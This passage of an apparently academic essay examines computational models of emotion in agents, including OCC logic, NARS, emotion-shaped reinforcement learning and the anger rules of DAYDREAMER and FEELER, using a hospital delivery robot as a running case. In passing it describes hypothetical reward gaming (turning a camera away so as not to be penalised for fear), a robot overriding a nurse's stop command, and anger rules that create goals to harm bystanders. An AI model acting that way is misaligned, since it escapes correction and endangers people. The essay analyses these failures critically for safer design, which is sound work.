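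| Fear | It believes that the plan could also leave the goal unachieved | Continuing the plan without checking it, or at all once fear exceeds hope |
| Joy | It believes that a goal, or part of one, has been achieved | Taking further steps towards what it has already achieved |
| Distress | It believes that a goal, or part of one, has been undermined | Repeating the step that failed |

While the corridor is clear, the robot hopes that its route will work and doesn't compare it with others. When a person appears, the robot also fears that the route will fail, and if this fear grows stronger than its hope, it must make a new plan. If it chooses the next wing and finds the lift there out of order, distress stops it from pressing the button again. The emotions restrict what the robot may do with its plans, while the planner still works out the individual movements.

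Designers and critics can derive the consequences of such conditions before anyone builds an agent. In an early (2007) version of the logic, an agent fears that plan *p* will fail to achieve goal *g* exactly when it hopes that *p* will achieve *g* and believes that carrying out *p* might leave *g* unachieved. *Modeling the Experience of Emotion* (2009) points out that under this definition an agent can feel fear only if it also feels hope, and that an agent that knows of no plan feels neither.

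This would be a serious fault in the robot. If two locked fire doors trapped it in a stretch of corridor, it would have no plan for reaching the ward and therefore no fear of being late, even though its delivery would be in greater danger. Nothing would prompt it to call for help. The OCC model itself requires only the prospect of something undesirable for fear to arise, so a designer can avoid the fault by tying fear to the threatened goal instead of to a plan.

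Dastani and Lorini's later paper *A logic of emotions* (2012) also used logic to analyse the same four emotions. It used modal logic, which can express what an agent believes to be possible or certain. The paper went beyond what triggers each emotion, following it from appraisal through to coping. It was written with a view to agents that must divide limited computation in a changing and only partly predictable environment.

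*Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit a list of rules. It represents 16 emotional states in people and adds safety constraints on actions that would influence someone's emotions. Each state is a combination of appraisal values, and its name is only for human readers. It makes sense to represent an agent's own emotions the same way. A robot that stores only the word "fear" can't determine whether it should slow down to avoid a collision or speed up to meet a deadline, but the appraisal values contain that information.

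### How fear redirects NARS

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is a general-purpose reasoning program that Pei Wang began developing in the 1990s. It works on the assumption that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or computing resources, so it must constantly choose what to think about next. Li's 2021 dissertation gives it seven emotions: hope, fear, anxiety, satisfaction, disappointment, sadness and relief.

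An earlier version, from 2018, used direct rules. If the system wanted something and believed it had happened, it concluded that it felt happy, and nothing else changed. If it anticipated something it didn't want, it concluded that it felt fear, and another rule turned this fear into a desire to run away.

Li abandoned this design because the desire to run had no connection to the goal under threat. The system couldn't tell why it was afraid, so it couldn't choose a suitable response. A delivery robot with the rule "when afraid, back away" would do the right thing if a child appeared in front of it, but it would cause an accident if a trolley was approaching from behind. Covering every combination of situation and response would take an endless list of rules, which contradicts the assumption NARS is built on. If such a list did work, the robot could go straight from situation to action, and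 the emotion would add nothing.

The new design changes only how much attention each goal receives, and the system still chooses actions based on what it has learned. The emotion module ignores events that aren't relevant to a goal. For each relevant event, it determines valence by comparing how much the system desires the event with how strongly it believes the event has happened. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the neutral point.

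| The event is | The event | Valence | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Happens | Positive | The medicine arrives on time |
| Wanted | Does not happen | Negative | The robot misses the deadline |
| Unwanted | Happens | Negative | The robot touches someone |
| Unwanted | Does not happen | Positive | The robot passes someone without contact |

This is the pattern of an XNOR gate, a circuit that outputs 1 when its two inputs are the same, and it works for any event and any goal.

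The "unwanted" rows are less settled than the table suggests. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) argues that the logic behind NARS never specified how to reason about avoidance, and shows that even a simple example leads to a paradox. It attributes this to an ambiguity in negated goals and proposes a separate category of "anti-goals" for states to avoid, with an operation called "prevent" for when the agent must act to stop such a state from occurring. The delivery robot needs this distinction because avoiding contact could mean only not driving into anyone, or also moving aside when somebody walks backwards towards it. The XNOR rule correctly marks contact as bad in both cases, but it doesn't specify what the robot has to do about it.

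Fear also requires an expectation. NARS learns from the order of events that one tends to follow another, so when the first occurs, it anticipates the second. It becomes afraid if it rates the likelihood of an event it wants below 0.45, or of an event it doesn't want above 0.55. When the system can't predict what will happen, Li has it register anxiety instead.

Fear then raises the *priority* of the threatened goal, a number that affects how soon NARS processes it:

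*P*new = 1 − (1 − *P*old)(1 − *E*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *T*)

*P*old is the goal's previous priority, *E* is how strongly the system desires the goal, and *C* is the conflict between what it desires and what it anticipates. *T* represents time. (Li calls this an "or" operation but prints only the product of the four brackets. Without the subtraction from 1, a greater danger would lower the priority, so it must be a slip. *T* also has to rise as the event approaches, although the text defines it as the time remaining.)

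Suppose the robot's desire to deliver on time is 0.9 and it rates its chances at 0.3, so *C* is 0.6. If the previous priority was 0.2 and *T* is 0.5, the new priority is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.98. The robot is now unlikely to process recharging or map updates.

The formula fits wanted events better than unwanted ones. The system represents strong aversion as a desire value close to 0, so *E* contributes almost nothing when the robot is afraid of hitting somebody. Then only *C* reflects how bad the collision would be.

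Emotions in NARS therefore narrow the choice of goal, but the other goals keep their priorities and can return, and every action remains available. If the delivery robot's fear worked this way, the robot would still have up to 4,096 sequences to consider for the goal it was concentrating on. NARS does delete some new information, which first enters a buffer of limited size. When the buffer is full, NARS drops the items with the lowest priority, whether or not it has emotions.

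Li also changed when the emotion takes effect. The older module searched a list of events separately, and its results reached the reasoner one cycle late. In the new version, appraisal happens as an event enters the buffer, so fear can influence the current cycle. This matters if a robot is about to hit somebody, because fear has to take effect before the robot chooses its next movement.

### The aircraft game

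Li tested the emotions in a game by Boyang Xu, in which NARS controls a fighter plane and tries to shoot down enemy planes coming from the top of the screen. Every quarter of a second, NARS receives the enemy's position, which is left, right or straight ahead. It can move left, move right, stop or fire. It starts with no knowledge of the game and first learns from 200 random actions. Its only goal is to be "good", which it achieves by hitting an enemy.

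After training, the game stopped repeating this goal to NARS. In a 200-second test with hope and fear, NARS selected the goal for processing at least twice as often as without emotions, and it scored better. Without emotions, the goal usually had too little priority to prompt any action. The plane then stayed in one place, and because NARS did nothing, it couldn't correct the mistakes it had learned.

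This shows that the emotions kept the goal active, but a simpler method might have done so too. *NARS-FighterPlane* (Xu, 2021) describes an earlier version of the game that repeats the goal at regular intervals. NARS played badly at first but eventually hit almost every enemy, without Li's emotions. The two experiments used different versions of NARS, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the test is evidence that NARS needs emotions only if they work better than repeating the goal on a timer.

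The game also has only one goal, which competed for attention with everything else in the system's memory but not with other goals. The delivery robot's fear has to favour the right one of five goals, and the game provides no evidence that NARS could do this.

Disappointment instead weakened mistaken beliefs that would lead to bad actions. During the random actions, the plane might move left while an enemy was on its right, and a bullet might hit another enemy by luck. NARS could then conclude that it should move left when an enemy was on the right, and get stuck at the left edge of the screen. Whenever it expected a hit that didn't come, disappointment added evidence against this belief, until a better one had more support. This pruning is useful, but any program that learns from failed predictions does the same, so calling the error signal disappointment doesn't make it more effective.

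Emotions also caused a problem when NARS had learned a wrong move. Strong arousal could make it repeat the move so persistently that outside commands to go the other way had no lasting effect. The priority formula helps explain this, because its result is never lower than its largest input, and four moderate inputs of 0.5 already produce 0.94. Once an emotion has raised a priority, something else has to lower it. Relief does this when a feared event fails to happen, but it played no part in the game because the enemy planes kept coming.

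Li let emotions activate a goal only when its priority had fallen below a threshold, but acknowledged that this may not be the right answer. It wouldn't be enough in a hospital. A frightened robot that keeps returning to its own plan after a nurse has told it to stop is more dangerous than a robot without fear, so a stop command should bypass the priorities.

### Emotional tags on remembered episodes

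NARS uses its goals to work out the significance of each event. Borotschnig (2025), in *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that an agent could instead reuse its emotions from similar past events. The proposal is a thought experiment that Borotschnig describes as speculative, so it provides no evidence that the design works.

The agent stores each event with a tag for the associated emotion. When it meets a new situation, it finds similar stored events and applies their tags to the new one. It then combines these emotions with those arising from its current needs, such as recharging a low battery. The combined state influences which action it takes, with fear favouring avoidance and joy favouring approach. If the agent also has a slower reasoning process, that process can refine the choice after the emotions have suggested a first set of candidates.

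This design prunes options before the agent predicts anything. A tag already summarises how earlier episodes turned out, so the agent doesn't have to estimate each outcome, as it would with an ordinary utility function. Without examining even the 81 sequences left in the calculation above, the delivery robot could compare its eight actions with its memories and pick one with a favourable tag. This is very fast, but it gives the robot no prediction of what will happen two steps later.

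How the agent combines its memories matters a lot. One simple method is to average their tags, giving more weight to episodes that are more similar to the present case. Suppose the robot has squeezed past people four times. Three attempts went smoothly, and each has a tag of +0.2 and a similarity of 0.9. In the fourth, the robot knocked over a drip stand, and that episode has a tag of −1 and a similarity of 0.6. The weighted average is (3 × 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.6) ÷ 3.3, or about −0.02, which is practically neutral. If the robot is running late, even a weak need to hurry will lead it to squeeze past.

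The average hides a rare but serious accident, which the tag was supposed to flag. For actions that could hurt someone, it would be better to use the worst tag among the similar episodes. The robot would then be overcautious after one bad experience, but in a hospital corridor that is better than hurting someone.

In the debate about search, Ransom objected that an unfamiliar option has no emotional mark. Using similarity partly answers this, because the robot can borrow a mark from a similar situation. But it then needs a good measure of similarity, which is another form of the problem of recognising situations. A patient lying on the floor may look like a laundry bag the robot once drove around without trouble. Borotschnig supports the proposal with research on transference, in which people unconsciously carry over emotional expectations from past experiences to new ones. This is a reasonable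 precedent, but people who do this often misjudge those they have just met.

### Emotion as reward, bias or temperature

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveys 52 papers that combine this method with emotions. Some researchers treat an emotion as feedback about what has happened, and others as an influence on the next action. Programmers usually derive the emotions from quantities the method already uses, such as the estimated value of a situation, rather than having the agent learn them.

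A common version is *Q-learning*. The agent keeps a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each situation *s*, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After an action leads to reward *r* and a new situation *s′*, the agent updates its estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new situation. The learning rate *α* sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and *γ* sets the weight given to later rewards. The expression in square brackets is the difference between what the agent just experienced and what it expected.

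An emotion can change the reward *r*. If the programmer subtracts 1 from *r* whenever the robot is afraid, and *α* is 0.1, one frightening trip through a corridor makes the value of entering it 0.1 lower than it would otherwise have been. Further frightening trips lower it more. The robot learns to take another route before there is anything to fear, so it doesn't have to decide in an emergency.

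But the change outlasts the emotion, and it alters what the robot is trying to achieve. Moerland and colleagues note that designers can express a goal in reinforcement learning as a positive reward for reaching a certain state. Rewarding an emotion therefore gives the agent something close to a new goal. If relief is rewarded, the robot may learn to drive close to people and swerve away, because each swerve triggers relief. If fear is penalized, the robot may learn to turn its camera away from people, since it can't be afraid of somebody it doesn't detect.

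An emotion can also leave the learned values alone and affect only the choice between actions. Many agents choose with the *softmax* rule, which gives every action a probability that depends on its value:

*p*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / *τ*) ÷ Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*) / *τ*)

The sum is over all available actions *b*, and *τ* is the *temperature*. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random, while at a low one it nearly always takes the highest-valued action. Fear could lower the temperature, or it could act as a bias by subtracting a penalty from one action's value when the agent chooses. The table shows both effects for three of the robot's actions.

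| Action | Value | Probability at *τ* = 1 | Probability at *τ* = 0.1 | Probability at *τ* = 1 with a penalty of 1 on squeezing past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1.0 | 44% | 88% | 50% |
| Ask the person to move | 0.8 | 36% | 12% | 41% |
| Squeeze past | 0.2 | 20% | 0.03% | 8% |

Lowering the temperature strengthens whatever preferences the robot already has. This works well if its values are accurate. But if it has wrongly learned that squeezing past is best, fear will make it squeeze past almost every time. A bias is safer in this respect because the designer can direct it against a known danger. Both effects end when the emotion fades.

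Neither method saves much computation in ordinary Q-learning, because the agent looks up each action's value instead of searching through sequences of actions. An emotion could save more in *model-based* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns how its actions change the world and uses this knowledge to plan. The agent could use the bias to decide which actions to explore while planning, as well as which one to carry out.

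Emotions can also change which goal an agent pursues. Moerland and colleagues describe how researchers drew on *homeostasis*, the biological principle of keeping quantities such as blood sugar within safe limits, to build agents that switch goals according to their internal state. A robot built this way gives more weight to recharging as its battery runs down.

Research since that survey has given emotions wider control. Borotschnig describes a 2019 model by Gros in which satisfaction and boredom help an agent choose tasks, and 2022 work by Barthet and colleagues in which emotional signals guide exploration. In a 2020 design by Schillaci and colleagues, emotions arise from changes in the agent's prediction errors, and the agent uses them to generate its own goals. This may help a robot learn unfamiliar skills, but it goes beyond pruning, and any goal generated by an emotion needs separate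 justification.

### Removing an option or lowering its weight

The 2010 logic removes choices outright, which is hard pruning. Raising priorities in NARS and lowering the temperature in the softmax rule are soft pruning.

If an action must never happen, the designer has to use hard pruning, which sets the action's probability to exactly zero. At the low temperature in the table, the robot still squeezes past with a probability of 0.03 per cent. If it faced that choice ten times a second for an hour, it would squeeze past about 11 times in 36,000 choices.

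Hard pruning also reliably reduces the search, whereas soft pruning does so only if the planner evaluates the highest-weighted options first and can stop early. A planner that evaluates all 20,480 sequences before choosing saves no computation, whatever their weights.

With a planner that can stop early, however, soft pruning adapts to the time available. At one millisecond per sequence, the robot could evaluate the 81 sequences that fear favours in less than a tenth of a second. In half a second it could evaluate those and 419 more, and in 20 seconds nearly all of them, so with enough time the 19 per cent chance of losing the best plan would almost disappear. With hard pruning, that chance stays the same however much time the robot has.

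Hard pruning can also leave an agent with nothing to do when several emotions are active, even if each restriction seems reasonable by itself. Fear of contact limits the delivery robot to waiting, slowing down or asking the person to move. Fear of being late then removes waiting and slowing down. If the person ignores two requests, distress rules out asking again, and the robot has no options left. Soft pruning can't cause this, because some option always has the highest weight. A designer who uses hard pruning has to add a default action that no emotion can remove, which for this robot could be stopping and calling a member of staff.

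A sensible design would use hard pruning only for a short list of dangerous actions, which people can review in advance, and would keep goals available. Removing four of the five goals saved the robot only a factor of 5, and a robot whose only goal is to avoid contact can achieve it perfectly by never moving. Removing the other goals is even worse if the remaining one is harmful, because the robot has nothing to weigh against it.

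## How a rule for anger creates a goal to harm

Two short rules are enough to give an agent a harmful goal. One turns a failure into anger at whoever caused it, and the other turns that anger into a desire for revenge. *Towards a Computational Theory of Human Daydreaming* (Mueller and Dyer, 1985) describes DAYDREAMER, a program that contains both rules and was built to imitate how people's thoughts wander after something happens to them.

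### Revenge in DAYDREAMER

The main example combines several people's reports of their own daydreams. A man goes alone to a cinema in Los Angeles and happens to sit near an actress he has always had a crush on. They talk, and he embarrasses himself by not knowing who directed the film. When he asks her out for a drink afterwards, she says she has other plans. In one of the daydreams that follow, he becomes a bigger star than she is. She calls him, they go out, and he eventually dumps her.

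The program worked through a shorter version in which the actress was Debra Winger. It asked her for a date, and the user typed in that she refused. In its daydreaming mode, the program recorded that its goal had failed and became displeased. It first tried to make the failure acceptable by imagining that she had said yes. In this daydream it followed her to Paris and lost its job, so the refusal seemed less bad and its displeasure fell.

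Then the rule for anger applied: "IF person caused a self goal failure THEN activate anger toward person." Another rule turned the anger into a goal: "IF negative affect directed toward person THEN activate control goal to gain revenge." (A control goal steers the daydreaming, unlike personal goals such as friendship, food and possessions.) The program imagined that it studied acting, that Winger came to like it and that it turned her down, and then reported that it felt pleased.

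The rule for anger requires only that somebody caused the failure. Winger did nothing wrong by refusing a date, so under the OCC model the program would have responded with distress, not anger. The rule also doesn't depend on how much the failure still matters. In the published trace, the program had reasoned away most of its displeasure before it became angry, but it still formed a goal of revenge.

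DAYDREAMER's planner can relax constraints, ignoring some of the conditions that a realistic plan has to meet. Mueller and Dyer set the level of relaxation according to the goal. When the program looks for a way it could have avoided a failure, the level is low, because the answer should be useful next time. For revenge the level is high, so becoming a world-famous actor is an acceptable step. Other planning programs of the time relaxed constraints to reduce the search, but Mueller and Dyer point out that in daydreaming this can increase it. Anger in DAYDREAMER therefore widens the choice of goals and actions, since it adds a goal and admits more ways of reaching it.

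None of this hurts the real Debra Winger or anyone else, because the program only imagines its revenge. Mueller and Dyer use the revenge goal to replace the bad emotion from the failure with a good one, and an imagined victory is enough for that.

But the program's daydreams can affect what it does later. In another daydream, it worked out that it should have asked for Winger's telephone number. When the user typed in that it was near her again, it asked for the number. Mueller and Dyer demonstrated this kind of learning only for the telephone number, but the program stores its revenge daydreams in the same memory. They also describe how it could reuse a revenge story. In the story, a man rejected by an interviewer imagines becoming a company president years later and turning the interviewer away. After the actress's refusal, the program could retrieve this story and adapt it into one in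 which the program becomes an influential director and refuses her a part. Adapting an old revenge takes less effort than inventing a new one, so a robot that rehearsed revenge while idle would have plans ready. Mueller and Dyer also list keeping real and imagined experiences apart as an unsolved problem.

### FEELER and the Affective Reasoner

Three years earlier, Pfeifer's *A computer simulation approach to the study of emotional behavior* had presented FEELER, a program with a stricter rule for anger. FEELER becomes angry at a person only if its current state is bad for it and that person caused the state, "was in control", and is the target of the emotion. In Pfeifer's example, the program is on its way to the airport when the taxi gets a flat tyre. If the tyre ran over a nail, the driver was not in control and the rule doesn't apply. The requirement of control is close to the condition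 Lazarus wanted, that the person could have acted otherwise.

Once FEELER is angry, several rules can give it new goals. One creates "the goal to harm" the person it is angry at, for instance by insulting, hitting or yelling at them. Another rule creates a goal to reassess the anger, and a third makes the program count to ten so that the anger has time to decay. Pfeifer notes that the program doesn't have to pursue any of these goals, because a high-level mechanism for resolving conflicts decides among them. However, he lists this mechanism among the issues he had addressed only marginally or not at all.

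Another rule lets FEELER become angry at someone without meeting the strict conditions for anger. If it is already angry and a different person comes into view, it becomes angry at that person as well. Pfeifer included this rule because angry people do snap at bystanders. If the delivery robot had this rule as well as the rule for harm, and was angry at a nurse for blocking the corridor, it would become angry at the next visitor it met and form a goal to harm someone who had nothing to do with the delay. Pfeifer also describes a possible rule by which an angry program assumes that the other person wants to harm it. He aimed to describe how people behave, and these rules do that reasonably well, but a designer who copied them would copy people's faults too.

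*The Affective Reasoner* (Elliott, 1992) used the OCC conditions to simulate taxi drivers in Chicago. One driver, Tom, has a goal of getting through the day without a speeding ticket. When a policeman gives him one, Tom gets angry only if he believes that the police shouldn't stop motorists who are driving at the same speed as everyone else. A driver without this principle would only be distressed.

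An angry driver in Elliott's program might slam a door, hit someone, decide that the matter is unimportant, or plan revenge. The program groups such responses into about twenty categories, and users enable different categories for different drivers. After a small tip, one driver is rude to the passenger, while another smiles and pretends not to care. Elliott mentions small ready-made plans for revenge as one kind of response, but his research put little emphasis on them. The categories are a crude control because users normally switch each one on or off for all negative emotions together. Disabling long-term planning would prevent revenge, but it would also prevent a remorseful driver from planning how to make amends.

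| Program | Condition for anger | What anger can lead to | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAYDREAMER | Someone caused a goal to fail | A goal to gain revenge | The program only imagines the revenge |
| FEELER | Someone who was in control caused a bad state | A goal to harm, to reassess or to count to ten | A mechanism that was largely missing |
| Affective Reasoner | Someone's blameworthy act blocked a goal | One or more responses from a list, possibly revenge | The user can disable categories of response |

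None of these programs could physically harm anyone. In 1995 Rosalind Picard, the MIT researcher who named the field of affective computing, warned that a computer able to express emotions may one day act on them, with tragic results if it has the means. Her example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its crew. The film isn't evidence of how likely this is, but the warning applies to FEELER because its rule for harm would be the same if the output went to a motor instead of a screen.

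### What angry people want

Human anger can also create a goal to harm. In *Functions of Anger in the Emotion System*, Roseman (2018) uses the term *emotivational goals* for the goals people want to pursue when they feel an emotion, as distinct from the goal whose failure set off the emotion. These are the human counterpart of emotion-generated goals in artificial agents. For anger, Roseman lists hurting the target, getting revenge, and compelling the target to behave differently.

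It is less clear which of these matters most. In a 1982 survey by James Averill, which Roseman reviews, 93 per cent of people said they had felt like acting aggressively when angry, and 83 per cent had done so. But the aggression was mostly verbal, with 82 per cent feeling like attacking in words and only 40 per cent physically. Seventy-five per cent responded in a non-aggressive way, such as talking the matter over. The target was a friend or loved one in 54 per cent of cases. In another study, spouses had an urge to hurt their partner physically in only 7 per cent of angry incidents and an impulse towards revenge in 2 per cent.

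A parent who is angry about a child's untidy room usually wants the room tidied, and the anger is likely to fade once the child has cleaned it. Roseman suggests that harm may be an intermediate goal, used to change the target's behaviour and deter similar acts. Some evidence for this comes from experiments by Mario Gollwitzer and colleagues, in which people who took revenge were more satisfied if the offender admitted being at fault, which shouldn't have mattered if they only wanted the offender to suffer. However, their satisfaction was not related to how angry they were, which weakens the link to anger. If Roseman is right, FEELER's rule copies the harm that angry people do but omits their purpose in doing it.

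People also become angry less reliably than these programs do. In a study by Eddie Tong, the probability that someone felt anger was 0.21 when they judged an event unfair, 0.33 when they also found it unpleasant, and 0.39 when they held others responsible as well. FEELER becomes angry every time its conditions are met, so a robot with such a rule could be angry far more often than the people it is modelled on.

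Roseman thinks that Tong's study may have missed an important appraisal, *control potential*, which is the sense that one can do something about the event. In Roseman's theory, people who blame someone but feel unable to do anything tend towards dislike, while those who feel able to act become angry. The evidence on this is mixed. Even if the theory is right, a designer should hesitate to copy this rule into a robot, because the robot would get angry most easily at the people it could hurt most easily. For example, a strong robot can do more about a frail patient in its way than about a porter with a loaded trolley, so it would get angry more easily at the patient.

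### Four ways the goal goes wrong

Some of the harm comes from mistaken blame. DAYDREAMER targets anyone who causes a failure, so it would form a goal of revenge against the patient who fainted. FEELER avoids this only if another rule correctly determines that the patient was not in control. Elliott's example is a man who yells at his car because he blames it for thwarting one of his goals. If the delivery robot is blocked 40 times a day and wrongly blames someone in 5 per cent of cases, it will form two goals a day to harm people who did nothing wrong.

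Anger can also make the next mistake more likely. The psychologists Julie Goldberg, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock made people angry about a serious crime and then asked them to judge unrelated acts of harm. The anger carried over to these judgments, but only when the criminal had gone unpunished. The psychologists describe such people as "intuitive prosecutors" who need less evidence to conclude that someone meant harm. An agent whose anger had the same effect could go from one justified accusation to several unjustified ones.

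A different problem arises if the agent wants harm for its own sake. Let *U* be the robot's ordinary utility for a plan, *H* the harm that the plan does to the person it blames, and *w* the weight that anger gives to this harm. The robot then ranks plans by

*U′* = *U* + *w* · *H*

Suppose the robot could get the medicine to the ward on time either by asking the person to step aside or by knocking them over, and that *U* is 10 for each. Asking does no harm, so it scores 10. Knocking the person over does one unit of harm, so it scores 10 + *w*, and the robot prefers it however small *w* is. If harm were only a means of clearing the corridor, it would not appear in the sum, and even a slight penalty for contact would make the robot ask. DAYDREAMER's definition of retaliation has the same fault. It requires one party to get a good outcome by causing a bad one for the party that first harmed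 it, so a plan that made the program happy and left Winger no worse off would not count as retaliation.

The goal may also have no condition that ends it. A goal to deliver medicine by three o'clock ends when the medicine arrives, but FEELER's rule for harm doesn't specify how much harm is enough or what happens to the goal when the anger fades. If the robot's anger halves every ten minutes, less than 2 per cent is left after an hour, but a goal stored separately may still have its full weight. The rule about bystanders makes this worse, because in a busy corridor someone new comes into view every few seconds and renews the anger. DAYDREAMER's design is better here, because imagining revenge produces a pleased state and the program then moves on to something else. People also seem to have natural end points, such as an apology or the knowledge that someone has already punished the offender,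 but a robot that can't recognise either would lack them.

Finally, pruning can remove the harmless alternatives. Suppose that, when calm, the robot gives these weights to four goals for dealing with the person in the corridor: reroute 0.7, ask 0.65, wait 0.5 and push 0.3. To save computation, it keeps only the goals within 0.1 of the highest weight. The cut-off is 0.6, so only reroute and ask remain. If anger then triples the weight of push to 0.9, the cut-off rises to 0.8, and push is the only goal left.

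The anger didn't change the weight of any harmless goal. Rerouting still has a weight of 0.7, which was the highest before the robot became angry, but the robot no longer considers it. With pruning, anger raises the chance of pushing from 0 to 100 per cent. If the robot instead chose among all four goals with probabilities in proportion to their weights, the chance would rise only from 14 to 33 per cent.

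The change is also abrupt, as the table shows for different strengths of anger.

| Anger multiplies the weight of pushing by | Weight of pushing | Cut-off | Goals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no anger) | 0.30 | 0.60 | Reroute, ask |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Reroute, ask, push |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | Reroute, ask, push |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Push |

The robot never considers pushing when the multiplier is below 2, but above about 2.7 pushing is the only goal it considers. A designer who tested the robot only when it was mildly annoyed would see no sign of the problem. Relying on a safety check that rejects pushing after the pruning would also be risky, because the robot would have no goals left. Any repair to the rule therefore has to take the order of these steps into account.

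Correcting the rule for anger would not prevent this last failure, which can happen even if the person in the corridor is at fault and the robot's only reason for pushing is to get past.

### Whether anger needs a goal to harm

There is a serious case for giving an agent something like anger, because an agent that never objects to anything is easy to exploit. If the delivery robot always takes the long way round, the staff learn that nothing happens to them when they leave trolleys in the corridor. Fifteen four-minute detours a day add up to an hour, and patients wait longer for their medicine.

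Roseman brings together several functions psychologists have proposed for anger that would help with this. Anger may stop transgressions, deter the offender and others from repeating them, and redress injustice. It may also work as a form of bargaining. In John Tooby and Leda Cosmides's theory, an angry person becomes less willing to cooperate and more willing to harm the other person, which gives the other person a reason to take the angry person's interests more seriously. Roseman thinks the specific function of anger is to coerce someone into acting differently.

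Deterrence is the best argument for a real desire to harm. Once the damage is done, punishing the offender often does the punisher more harm than good, so an agent that calculates without emotion will let the offence pass, and others will learn to ignore its threats. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions solve this problem. If people know that someone will take revenge even to his own detriment, they will avoid provoking him.

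This argument is plausible for people, who can't easily prove what they will do later. A robot's designer can instead program a fixed response in advance, such as reporting every blocked corridor to the ward manager, and tell the staff about it. The response has to be reliable and unwelcome enough to deter them, but the robot doesn't need to value the staff being worse off. If reporting stops working, the hospital can choose another response.

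Enforcing norms doesn't require the angry party to punish the offender either. In the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, anger didn't carry over if the criminal had been punished, even though the participants had no part in the punishment. It seems to be enough that somebody deals with the offence. For a hospital robot, that should be a person with the authority to deal with it, who can also find out whether the trolley was there for a good reason.

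To bargain, an agent must be able to make the other side worse off, but it can do this by withdrawing help. The robot could deliver last to a ward that keeps blocking its route, as long as this didn't endanger patients. This still leaves somebody worse off, so it needs limits. But it ends when the ward clears the corridor, whereas a goal to harm would still be unmet.

Anger may also help an agent overcome obstacles. In *Improving Situated Agents Adaptability Using Interruption Theory of Emotions*, Raïevsky and Michaud (2008) gave simulated agents artificial anger and fear. These emotions arose when what an agent was doing differed from what it intended, and they signalled that its usual way of making decisions no longer suited the situation. In simulations of group foraging, the model improved several measures of performance at once. It did so by detecting when an agent was stuck, which requires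 neither an opponent nor a goal to harm one. The result covers anger and fear together, so it doesn't establish how much anger contributed.

Slater, Moreton and Buckley (2008) point out in *A.I. Techniques for Modelling Anger in Emotional Agents* that killing or attacking others is often central to computer games. A rule that makes an angry opponent seek revenge may make a game better, and only fictional characters get hurt. That doesn't justify using the same rule in a hospital, where an agent could hurt real people.

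A goal to change someone's behaviour can therefore achieve most of what the defenders of anger want. It is still dangerous if the agent can choose any means, because the agent could threaten or injure people to make them change. But the goal can end when the behaviour changes, and it gives the agent no reason to prefer a harmful plan to a harmless one that works equally well.

### Angry actions without goals

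All of these arguments assume that an angry agent harms someone because it has a goal to do so. Some philosophers doubt that this is always true of people. In 1991 Rosalind Hursthouse argued that people do some things intentionally but not for any reason, such as gouging out the eyes in a photograph of someone they hate. In her view, they do these things because they are in the grip of an emotion.

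Michael Smith defends the traditional view that a desire and a belief explain every action. On this view, the woman with the photograph wants to scratch out the eyes and believes that what she is doing will achieve that. But anyone can invent a desire to fit an action after seeing it. If a man slams a door after an insult, the view implies that he wanted to slam it, without independently explaining why an insult should produce that desire.

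The dispute partly depends on what a goal is. In ordinary behaviour, a goal both guides the choice of action and determines when the action has succeeded. The delivery robot's goal of reaching the ward guides its choice of route and determines when it stops. Anger may separate these two functions. It makes people hit and shout, but what would satisfy them may be an apology, which they need not have in mind when they act. A man who slams a door when nobody is there to hear it can't be aiming at an apology. On this view, his action has a cause, but no single goal both guides it and determines when it has succeeded.

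Andrea Scarantino and Michael Nielsen take a position closer to Smith's. They hold that an emotion supplies an abstract goal, such as attacking an opponent, and that the person then decides whether and how to pursue it, perhaps by picking up a bottle. This fits planned revenge well but is less convincing for the slammed door, which seems to involve no deliberation. Human anger probably includes both kinds of action, and neither theory has to explain every case.

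The designer of a machine decides whether its anger creates a goal to harm or triggers a response directly. FEELER's rule creates an explicit goal to harm, while a slammed door in Elliott's program can be a simple response that the program selects from a list. An inspector who searched a robot's goals would find FEELER's rule but would miss a direct connection from anger to the force of the motors. That connection could injure somebody even though the robot had no goal to do so. A language model has no written list of goals to search. A direct connection also has no condition for success, so the robot stops only when its anger fades or something else intervenes.

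However, a robot can do less harm if its anger triggers a harmful response without creating a goal to harm. It may push too hard while the person is in front of it, but it won't look up when the person's shift ends or wait by the lift. With a goal to harm, its planner could choose both actions as steps toward that goal.

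## Restricting the goals an emotion may create

The simplest way to keep emotions from creating harmful goals is to stop them from creating any goals. The designer lists every goal the agent can have, so an inspector can read the whole list before the agent enters service. An emotion can only raise or lower the weights of the goals on that list. NARS works roughly this way, as does PsychSim, a simulation that Li and colleagues describe. In PsychSim, emotional appraisal shifts the weights of competing goals according to the social consequences the agent expects.

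However, the list doesn't determine how the robot pursues its goals. Suppose the delivery robot has only two, to arrive on time and to avoid contact, and scores each plan as

score = *W* × (chance of arriving on time) − 10 × (chance of contact)

*W* is the weight on punctuality, which is 5 when the robot is calm. Fear of being late doubles it.

| Plan | Chance of arriving on time | Chance of contact | Score when calm | Score when afraid |
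|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the person to move | 0.60 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Squeeze past | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.75 | 6.5 |

The frightened robot squeezes past and accepts a 30 per cent chance of hitting someone, although both goals came from its designer.

The robot's preference changes when *W* reaches about 8.3, so capping *W* at 8 would prevent the change. But that cap works only for these numbers. On a ward where people seldom step aside, asking them to move might give the robot a 0.3 chance of arriving on time, and it would then squeeze past even when calm. A rule that rejects any plan with more than a 2 per cent chance of contact works on both wards.

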